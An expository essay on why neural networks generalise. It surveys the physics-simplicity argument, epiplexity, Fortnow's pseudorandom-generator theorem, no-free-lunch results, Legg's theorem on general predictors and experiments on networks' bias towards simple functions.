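There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. A table listing the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights can recognise cats. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that networks can do this because physics restricts the functions people care about to a tiny and unusually simple class.

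The argument relies on four properties. The formulas of physics are usually low-order polynomials that rarely multiply more than four quantities together. Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, a property physicists call locality. The same laws hold at every place and time, a property called symmetry. Finally, complicated things arise through a hierarchy of simpler steps.

Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 consecutive readings of air pressure, and we want a formula for the logarithm of each possible recording's probability. The table shows how many numbers it takes to specify the formula as we add the first three properties one at a time.

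| Assumption added | What the formula contains | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A separate entry for every recording, with 256 levels per reading | 256^1,000 |
| Low order | A constant, each reading, its square, and the product of any two readings | 501,501 |
| Locality | The same, but with products of successive readings only | 3,000 |
| Symmetry | The same, with equal coefficients at every moment | 4 |

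(Lin and colleagues give 2,000 and 3 for the last two rows, which is correct if single readings appear only as squares.)

Hierarchy helps because a network with many layers can deal with one step at a time. Four units are enough to multiply two numbers u and v as accurately as we like. Near zero, a smooth unit's response is roughly a constant plus a multiple of its input and a multiple of the input's square. If we add the responses to u + v and −u − v and subtract the responses to u − v and v − u, the constants and the multiples of the input cancel, leaving a multiple of (u + v)² − (u − v)², which equals 4uv.

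To multiply 32 numbers, a network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications at four units each, for a total of 124 units in five layers. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^32 units, more than four billion, for the same task.

They also say where the argument weakens. When only some of the quantities in a simple system are observed, the pattern in those quantities is usually complicated. They expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, though still much closer to those systems than to random data. And even if the law is a low-order polynomial, it may not be visible in the weights of a trained network, partly because training uses limited data and may not find the best solution.

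Batterman and Woodward doubt that the argument covers image recognition. Brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edge, so the relation between two pixels is enough to tell whether they belong to the same object. But they argue that a network needs relations among three or more pixels at once to tell a dog from a cat. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 2 billion pairs of pixels but 47 trillion triples.

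Such images still follow a simple law. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, and found that the statistics of brightness look the same at different magnifications. Later researchers found similar laws in the standard image collections used to train networks. But this law holds for images of both dogs and cats, so a network can't use it to tell them apart. Batterman and Woodward conclude that the functions networks learn are "likely to be quite complicated", and they leave open whether those functions correspond to anything people would recognise.

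### Language and human behaviour

Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in a 2009 essay that physics is a poor model for the study of people. They titled it *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in answer to Wigner. Human behaviour has resisted elegant formulas, they argued, and even an incomplete grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to accept this complexity and collect more data. Google had counted the word sequences in a trillion words of text, and in tasks such as translation, simple methods with a lot of data beat more elaborate methods with less.

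A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most one in a hundred million of them. Most of these sequences never occur, which leaves plenty of room for regularity, but a learner has to read a lot to discover which ones occur.

Today's language models predict text far better than tables of counts did, so text must contain deeper regularities than the counts captured. But these models also learn from enormous amounts of text, and the essay seems right that nobody will find a short formula for English. Speakers obey the laws of physics, but the plural of "foot" is "feet" because of the history of the language, and that history is part of what Wigner called initial conditions, which the laws don't determine.

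### A glider in the Game of Life

Even where a short law determines everything that happens, a learner with limited computing power may be unable to use it. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Eighteen bits are enough to state this law, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight.

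A glider is a pattern of five live cells. After four steps, the same pattern reappears one cell away diagonally. After 400 steps it has moved 100 cells diagonally, so a glider that starts at row 10, column 10 and heads down and to the right will end up at row 110, column 110. To get this answer from the rules alone, a program with a board of 200 by 200 cells would have to update 40,000 cells 400 times, which is 16 million updates.

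The rules don't include gliders or their speed. Anyone can confirm the speed by working through four steps on paper, but only after noticing that gliders exist. To use the shortcut, a learner must store the glider's four shapes in each of its four directions, its speed, and what happens when it hits something. It also needs similar facts about the other objects that turn up on the board. These facts all follow from the 18 bits that specify the rules, but they take far more space to write down.

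### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much such a learner has to store. They start from description length and add a time limit. Let X be the data, and consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data within T steps. P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The total for P* has two parts:

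S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the *epiplexity*, the structure that the learner can extract, and H_T is the part that looks random to the learner. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, S_T is a few bits and H_T is about 1,000. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small. Epiplexity is high only if a long program improves the predictions enough to justify its length.

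The definition is meant to resolve a puzzle about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules of chess and the learning rule are both short, so someone could reproduce AlphaZero's weights from a short description, which means their Kolmogorov complexity is small. But the weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, so it seems wrong to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

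Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but reproducing the weights from their short description would take thousands of hours on specialised chips. That description is useless to a player who has to move within a minute, so the megabytes of stored weights are valuable. Both measures are correct, but only epiplexity accounts for the player's limited time.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quicker of their two methods takes the network's error on each batch of data before training on it, subtracts the finished network's error on that batch, and adds up the differences. For example, if the initial errors on four batches are 9, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and the finished network's error is 3 bits on each, the network has learned an estimated 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the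 error never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the error falls at once.

This method isn't rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound. The second method trains a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. Someone who has a copy of the student can reconstruct each example from a short message, whose length depends on how far the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The total length of these messages is an upper bound on the information in the student. The second method takes two to ten times as long to compute. The first method's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

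### Equally short laws, different amounts to learn

Finzi and colleagues applied these measures to rows of black and white cells like Wolfram's, except that every cell follows the same rule. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so each rule takes exactly eight bits to state. They trained networks to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules.

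| Rule | A cell's next colour | Structure learned | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Little | Little |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black | None | Maximal |
| 54 | Its own colour, reversed if either neighbour is black | Much | Moderate |

Rule 15 is easy because each step only shifts the pattern one cell to the right and reverses its colours. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, so each cell has the colour that the cell 48 places to its left had at the start. The networks made no progress on rule 30 but kept improving slowly on rule 54 as training went on. These two rules are almost the same, since swapping the roles of the cell and its left neighbour turns one into the other. At least for these systems, the length of a law does not predict how much a learner can extract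 from the data.

An experiment with rule 54 shows that the answer also depends on the learner. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, the direct networks did better, and the structure they stored grew with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because the step-by-step networks had learned to apply the eight-bit rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual. With natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more computing power to increase the measured structure.

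A predictor may even need skills that the process behind the data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason backwards from the clues. The researchers built a simple version with rule 30 by hiding some of the starting cells and training networks to predict the row four steps later. Hiding a few cells increased the structure that the networks learned, although the process that produced the data was no more complex. Each hidden cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so ten hidden cells allow 1,024. The training required also grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

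### Text and images

The same measures give some support to Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, records of chess games and small pictures, using networks with up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most structure, followed by chess, though structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three. In a separate estimate for a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, text again had more structure than images and video.

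This may help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images usually does not. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and a network could learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular purpose. In one test, networks that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves learned more structure than networks that saw the moves first. They were also clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

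The estimates for larger datasets rely on a common pattern in which a network's error falls as a power, β, of the dataset's size, D. With unlimited computing power, the estimated structure then grows in proportion to D^(1−β). If β = 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. If a few short regularities accounted for everything that networks can learn from text, the estimate would level off. So far it fits the view that there is always more to learn, but it is an extrapolation from the quicker and less rigorous method.

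### Treating complexity as chance

A learner can treat as chance whatever it can neither calculate nor store. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), Lance Fortnow argues that much of the power of language models comes from doing this. A model that predicts the next word must be able to quickly calculate a probability for every possible continuation. Many processes in the world are easy to run, but no one can quickly calculate the probabilities of their outcomes. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, compares the model's position to ours when we toss a coin and call the result random because working out the physics would be too hard.

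Fortnow proves a theorem about an extreme case, the outputs of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Such a generator is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, each output can be described in 128 bits plus the length of the program. Fortnow shows that any efficient model that predicts these outputs at least as well as pure guessing must be almost identical to pure guessing, so it will need about a million bits to record each output.

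The proof is that if the model did noticeably better on the generator's outputs than on real coin flips, someone could tell the two apart by checking the probability the model assigned to each string. By definition, no efficient program can do this for a secure generator. The model must therefore do about as well on the generator's outputs as on real coin flips, where nothing beats guessing. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

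Language is clearly not like this, since models predict it much better than chance. The theorem also leaves open how much of the world's complexity a model can learn and how much it has to treat as noise. Fortnow points out that even when a good and efficient model exists, training may not find it. If the data consist of encrypted messages, each followed by the original text, a model that contained the short key could predict every text from its encrypted version. But training can't be expected to find the key, because that would amount to breaking the code.

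A learner can therefore need to store far more than the world's laws contain, even when those laws are short. It has to record facts that the laws leave open, such as the colour of tyres. It also has to record results that follow from the laws but take too long to work out each time, such as the speed of a glider. Finzi and colleagues accept that a much simpler program might predict natural data by simulating basic physics, but they think no physically possible learner could run it. A shorter statement of the laws of physics would not help a language model with either kind of knowledge, so we shouldn't expect it to make the model smaller.

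## Whether one short learner can be general

A learner could start from a short rule even if it ends up storing far more than the world's laws contain. Two mathematical results limit how general such a learner can be, but they depend on problems that people almost never face. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than any other on average across all possible problems. A theorem by Shane Legg implies that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

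### When every labelling is equally likely

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem is about learners that see some labelled examples and have to guess the labels of the rest. Suppose four photographs are each labelled 1 (cat) or 0 (no cat), and the first two are labelled 1. One learner predicts 1 for the last two, and a perverse one predicts 0 for both. The table shows how many of the last two labels each learner would get right.

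| True labels of the last two | Guessing 1, 1 | Guessing 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of guesses also gets one out of two right on average. With ten possible labels instead of two, every learner would get 90% of the unseen cases wrong on average.

The averages are equal because the theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

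Lattimore and Hutter instead weight labellings by simplicity, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and prove that some learner then beats guessing. If every label so far is 1, this learner predicts 1 for the rest. The labelling with nothing but 1s has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many items there are. If a labelling departs from this pattern in a few places, its program has to specify those places. That takes more bits as the number of items grows, so the labelling's weight shrinks towards zero. In all other cases the learner does no worse than guessing. The advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak".

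They get a stronger result for a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small random sample of a large and simply described collection, the share of errors on the rest is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of examples)

For instance, if the true labelling of a million items takes 1,000 bits to describe to someone who already has the items, 100,000 labelled examples keep the errors to about 2%.

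The sample needs to be random. Suppose the label of each of the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 is its first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0, so it will probably learn to always answer 0 and get the other eight wrong. If we choose the strings by tossing coins, it will probably find the rule.

No computer can run this learner exactly, because it has to find the simplest labelling. But the result shows that a general learner would work only if the problems people give it tend to have short solutions.

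### Whether real problems are compressible

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems do have this property. They start with their own no-free-lunch theorem, which uses the fact that a model that can predict labels can also be used to compress them, by giving likely labels short codes. Therefore, no short model can predict labels that can't be compressed.

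Suppose someone picks n labels at random from C equally likely options. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model p then needs an average of at least

log₂ C − [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c] / n

bits per label, where c is a small constant. For a million random labels of two kinds, a 10,000-bit model and a δ of 1%, this comes to about 0.99 bits per label, against 1 bit for pure guessing. Such a model can be right at most about 56% of the time. With 100 million labels, the limit falls to 50.6%. A large network can still memorise random labels, but only by becoming about as complex as the labels themselves.

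Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same program compressed it only to 837 megabytes, which means much of the reduction in size came from the order of the text. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling.

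Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels alone for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each of its 50,000 training photographs is labelled as one of ten kinds of object, so the uncompressed labels take 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. They trained a network that could vary in only a few thousand directions and rounded off the resulting numbers. Someone who has the photographs can recover every label from the program code, the compressed network and a list of corrections to its predictions. The code takes about 20,000 bits, and all three parts together take far fewer bits than the uncompressed labels.

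This is good evidence that the labels have structure, but having a short description doesn't guarantee that they can be learned. The outputs of Fortnow's pseudorandom generator also have short descriptions, yet no efficient learner can predict them better than chance. People publish datasets partly because they expect a computer to learn something from them, so these datasets are a selected sample, like the fish in Eddington's net. This selection weakens conclusions about the world as a whole much more than conclusions about the problems people want a learner to solve.

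### Image networks on tables

A learner could do well on photographs because its designers built it for them. To test for a more general bias, Goldblum and colleagues gave image networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per entry. The networks still predicted the labels well, even though they used convolution, which suits photographs but not tables, where the order of the columns is arbitrary.

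Goldblum and colleagues explain most of this success with a bound on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training examples. For one fixed hypothesis, the chance that its error on n random examples is lower than its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). There are at most 2^K hypotheses with K-bit descriptions, so the chance that any of them is this misleading is at most 2^K times as large. If we set that chance equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

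ε = √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a 10,000-bit hypothesis, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is √[(6,931 + 3) / 100,000], or about 0.26. A model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong will then get at most about 31% of new cases wrong, whereas guessing among ten equally common labels gets 90% wrong. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if its file compresses well. If the compressed file took 100,000 bits, the gap could be as large as 0.83, and the guarantee would be nearly useless.

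On the tables, the bounds came close to the networks' actual errors. So a preference for simple functions can explain much of the networks' success, even though their other built-in assumptions were wrong for the task.

The same formula suggests that a computer could choose among specialised methods without human help. Suppose it tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best. With 99% confidence, that model's error on new cases will exceed its test error by no more than 2.4 percentage points (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser limit of 3.4). The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Training 100 million models would be prohibitively expensive, but the calculation shows that a short selection procedure could choose from a very large number of specialised models with little risk of picking one that did well only by luck.

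Goldblum and colleagues tried a small version of this by combining two image networks, with a penalty for relying on the larger one.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (small) | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (large) | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a penalty on the larger | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

ImageNet is much larger than the two CIFAR datasets. The combination matched the better network on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and came fairly close on CIFAR-100. Goldblum and colleagues treat it as one learner that works for both small and large datasets, but Minsky could have called it two specialists and a manager. The experiment shows that the rule for choosing between the networks can be very short, but it doesn't settle whether general ability needs separate parts.

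### GPT-3 and untrained networks

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models prefer simple sequences. They generated sequences of whole numbers from small formulas built only from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication, and division that drops the remainder. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula that produces it, which they could find by trying all the small formulas.

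The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as it would with Solomonoff's predictor. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller versions did. But GPT-3's training text presumably included many simple number sequences, so this experiment can't separate the bias of the learning rule from what the model learned from that text.

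For that reason, the researchers also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They had it generate a million sequences of ten binary digits and measured the complexity of each as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The sequence 0000000000 has a complexity of 1, and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Simple sequences again appeared exponentially more often. An untrained network can therefore predict the next digit better than chance if the true sequence is simple, although its average accuracy over all possible sequences is still exactly 50%, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

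For sequences of 100 digits, the average complexity was 98.4 for random digits, 98.0 for untrained networks and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The difference between random digits and untrained networks is very small, but it is statistically beyond doubt because each average comes from 100,000 sequences. Replacing one random sequence in 270 with a single repeated digit would lower the average by about the same amount. A random process would almost never produce such a sequence, so untrained networks could produce the simplest patterns far more often than chance and still have nearly the same average. Still, most of the trained models' bias toward simplicity came from the text they were trained on.

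These models are old, and the image networks were small, so the experiments don't measure how strong the preference is in current systems. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that all real datasets share this structure. But their evidence is enough to answer the common argument that, because of Wolpert's theorem, designers must build a new learner for every kind of problem.

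### Legg's theorem

Almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers only infinite sequences that some program can print, and still finds a limit. A predictor here is a program that reads the digits so far and always guesses the next one. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time and data.

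The proof begins, like Putnam's argument, with a sequence that goes against every guess of a given predictor. If the predictor guesses 0 at first and after that always repeats the last digit, for example, the defeating sequence is 101010…

Legg's next step is to measure how complex the defeating sequence is. A program can print it by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. If p is the shortest form of the predictor, ω is the sequence and the extra instructions take c bits, then

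K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Combining the two inequalities gives

K(p) > n − c

If c is 100, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 9,900 bits.

Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than this minimum exists. It uses all programs of up to n bits and stores h, the number of them that print digits forever rather than stopping or getting stuck. After seeing k digits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit.

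Suppose there were only four programs. A prints 010101…, B prints 000000…, C prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything else, and D prints 011111…, but very slowly. Three of these print forever, so h is 3. After seeing 01, the predictor waits until three programs have printed three digits, which means waiting for D. A and D both match 01, and the predictor follows A and guesses 0. If the next digit is 1, it drops A and follows D. Without h, it couldn't distinguish C, which will never print a third digit, from D, which eventually will, so it would have no way to determine when to stop waiting.

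Someone would have to write h into the predictor, because no program can calculate it for every n. If a 10,000-bit program could, a predictor could use it to learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. The predictor would need only that program, a few fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. It would then be far shorter than a million bits, which Legg's theorem rules out. His existence proof therefore doesn't show how to build the predictor, because nearly all of the predictor's length is h, which nobody has a general method for finding.

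Legg then uses an argument like Chaitin's to show that such predictors can't be identified by mathematical proof either. A program could go through every possible proof in some consistent system of axioms, stop when it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and print that predictor. If the axioms and search instructions take 900 bits, and n is 2,000, which takes about 11 bits to write, the program has about 911 bits, so the predictor it prints can have a complexity of at most about 911 bits. But a predictor that powerful must have a complexity of about 2,000 bits, so the search can never succeed. Beyond some value of n, no such proof exists, although infinitely many predictors have the property. Legg estimates that this happens at around n = 1,000 for reasonable axioms.

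He concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see no hope for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. But the claim that mathematicians can't prove covers every sequence up to a given complexity. They can still prove narrower claims about a learner, such as the bound on errors that Goldblum and colleagues used.

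### Whether capable models must be inscrutable

Legg's theorem is about a predictor before it has seen any data. For a language model, that would be the training code, which can be short. Some people in debates about interpretability infer from the theorem that AI systems must become more complicated, and therefore harder to understand, as they become more capable. The theorem doesn't support this, because it places no limit on what the code turns into after training.

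In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth avoids this problem by treating the trained model as the predictor. But Legg's theorem requires success on *every* sequence up to some complexity, and a language model fails on some very simple ones. Suppose a model can see only the last 1,000 digits, and the sequence is 2,000 zeros followed by a 1, repeated forever. For much of each cycle, the model sees only zeros. The next digit is usually another 0, but once per cycle it is a 1, and the model can't tell when, so it will keep making mistakes forever. A model with a longer memory fails in the same way on a sequence with more zeros. A program of a few lines can print such a sequence, so the theorem implies almost nothing about how complex the trained model has to be.

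The theorem also allows short predictors to learn very complex sequences. A trivial example is a program that always guesses 0, which learns any sequence made of a million random digits followed only by zeros. Legg gives a much more powerful predictor. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then finds the first program that has printed those n digits and at least one more, and guesses the next digit that program printed. This short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth digit within 2^n steps for all large enough n. The sequence that defeats it takes longer than that to compute, because computing it requires running the predictor.

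Legg describes the sequences that require a complex predictor as practically impossible to compute, so no one is likely to need a model that predicts them. A general learner for all other sequences can be short, but its running time is an obstacle. Legg's short predictor takes up to 4.4 trillion steps to make one guess after 20 digits, and up to about 6 × 10^60 after 100 digits.

A predictor that has to be complex may still not be hard to understand. Legg's predictor with the built-in number h has a complexity of about n, however large n is, yet a few sentences can explain how it works. Nobody can calculate h in general, but its meaning is clear. High Kolmogorov complexity means only that a complete description is long. A telephone directory, for example, is long but easy to consult.

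A better reason to expect complicated models is that useful ones have to answer quickly. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it can't run many of the short algorithms that would generalise well. It may have to store results that a slower program could work out, as a player of the Game of Life remembers the speed of a glider. Legg thought progress would probably come from restricting both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected this to be much harder to analyse.

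## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

A learner benefits from a problem having a short solution only if it tends to choose short solutions. Nobody deliberately designed neural networks to do this, and a large network can memorise random labels. Yet trained networks usually predict new cases well, so something must steer them away from the many functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones.

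### Ten billion random networks

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) looks for this preference in untrained networks. The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs a single 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of 40 units and 2,001 adjustable numbers. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

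The researchers set every weight at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 7 × 10^18. The frequencies closely matched a formula that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and the tenth most common about once in 890. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but it can be checked over only about the first ten orders of magnitude with ten billion draws.

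The researchers measured complexity with a relative of the method behind zip files. It scans the list of 128 outputs and adds seven bits for each new pattern. A function that always outputs 0 scores 7. One that copies the last input gives 010101… and scores 21, while a list of coin flips typically scores well over 100. Every function that came up often had a low score. The result hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions, and they found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

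### Why common functions are simple

An argument from data compression explains this pattern. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. In the network experiment, the inputs are weights and the outputs are functions. Someone who has the procedure can run it on every possible input and list how often each output occurs. They can then give common outputs short codes, so that an output with probability P takes about log₂(1/P) bits. An output that occurs once in 1,024 draws therefore has a description of about ten bits, plus the length of the procedure. If the procedure is short, an output with no short description can't be common. In symbols,

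P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the procedure but not on x. If a is 1, every ten bits of extra complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 1,024.

Dingle and colleagues found that the bound works well for several different systems, including the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the body's daily rhythm and a model of financial trading. Among RNA sequences 55 letters long, half fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes.

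The bound sets only a maximum, so a simple output can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a procedure favours any output, because a procedure that produced all outputs equally often would satisfy it too. And it fails if the procedure itself takes a long description. Dingle and colleagues show this with a 32-by-32 grid filled at random with 1 and −1, which they multiply by a row of 32 binary digits, turning negative results into 0 and the rest into 1. Some outputs are far more common than others, but they aren't the simple ones, because the grid takes 1,024 bits to describe and its random entries determine which outputs are common. When the grid instead has a simple first row, and each later row is the one above shifted by one place, simple outputs are more common.

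The bound applies to a network with random weights because the network's architecture takes only a few lines to describe. It does not imply that a trained model will give simple outputs, because the trained weights are part of the procedure and may take millions of bits to describe.

### How much the preference helps

Valle Pérez and colleagues also connect these probabilities to errors on new cases. Suppose a network with random weights would fit all m training labels with probability P, and that training picks each function that fits in proportion to its probability. Then, with 95% confidence, the average error ε on new cases satisfies

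−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/0.05)] / (m − 1)

For 10,000 examples with two possible labels, the probability P that a network with random weights fits them all might be e^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^434. That is too small to ever observe, but it is large enough to guarantee an average error below 10%. If the network had no preference among labellings, P would be 2^(−10,000), and the guaranteed limit on the error would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

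Better evidence comes from changing a network's preference for simple functions and seeing whether its errors change. Chris Mingard, Valle Pérez and two colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They separated two influences on what a network learns. The *prior* is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of those weights. The *likelihood* is the probability of the training labels given that function, which is 1 if the function gets every label right and 0 otherwise. Together they predict what the network will learn, as in Solomonoff's predictor. Functions that contradict the data are eliminated, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

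To vary the prior, Mingard and colleagues increased the spread of the random weights in a ten-layer network from 1 to 8. The network's units apply tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The curve is nearly a straight line around zero, so with small weights an input of 0.3 becomes 0.29. If the weights are ten times larger, the same input becomes 0.995, and the unit acts almost like a switch. In a deep network with large weights, two nearly identical inputs can therefore end up far apart, which is why physicists call this the chaotic regime.

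They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any given training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. Networks with a spread of 1 did well when the target function was simple. Those with a spread of 8 did significantly worse on the same targets, and the functions they learned were usually more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

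Surprisingly, the worse networks were also strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that, at a spread of 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the average is so low that each of the simplest functions would still turn up only about once in 34 trillion draws. Complex functions turn up more often as a group because there are more of them, about 2^K at complexity K. The table shows what happens if each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), and if the bias is slightly weaker.

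| Complexity K | Number of functions | Relative total if each has 2^(−K) | Relative total if each has 2^(−0.8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 1 | 16 |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

With the stronger preference, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. At a spread of 1, the measured totals were nearly flat across levels of complexity. With the weaker preference, complex functions dominate, and training could not overcome this. In one comparison of 10,000 solutions, networks with a spread of 1 found only solutions with a complexity up to about 70, while networks with a spread of 8 found only solutions above that.

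Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, chance of fitting 64 random examples, while one that is wrong on 1% has about a 53% chance. They combined these probabilities with the prior, and the resulting prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent learned. For this small problem, the training algorithm seems to add little to what random sampling would find.

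The evidence for larger problems is less direct. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also made more errors when the researchers increased the spread of the weights or the number of layers, and random networks with these changes computed more complex functions. But the researchers could not calculate the likelihood for problems this large, so they could not repeat the full test.

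### Where the preference comes from

Many researchers attributed the preference to gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced it instead to particular components of the architecture by studying untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated the networks on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the output in three ways: how quickly it oscillates, what degree of polynomial is needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

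| Component | What it does | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Turns negative values into zero | Stays low at any depth or weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian curve | Replaces ReLU with a different curve | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each layer's activity to a standard range | Removes the influence of weight size |
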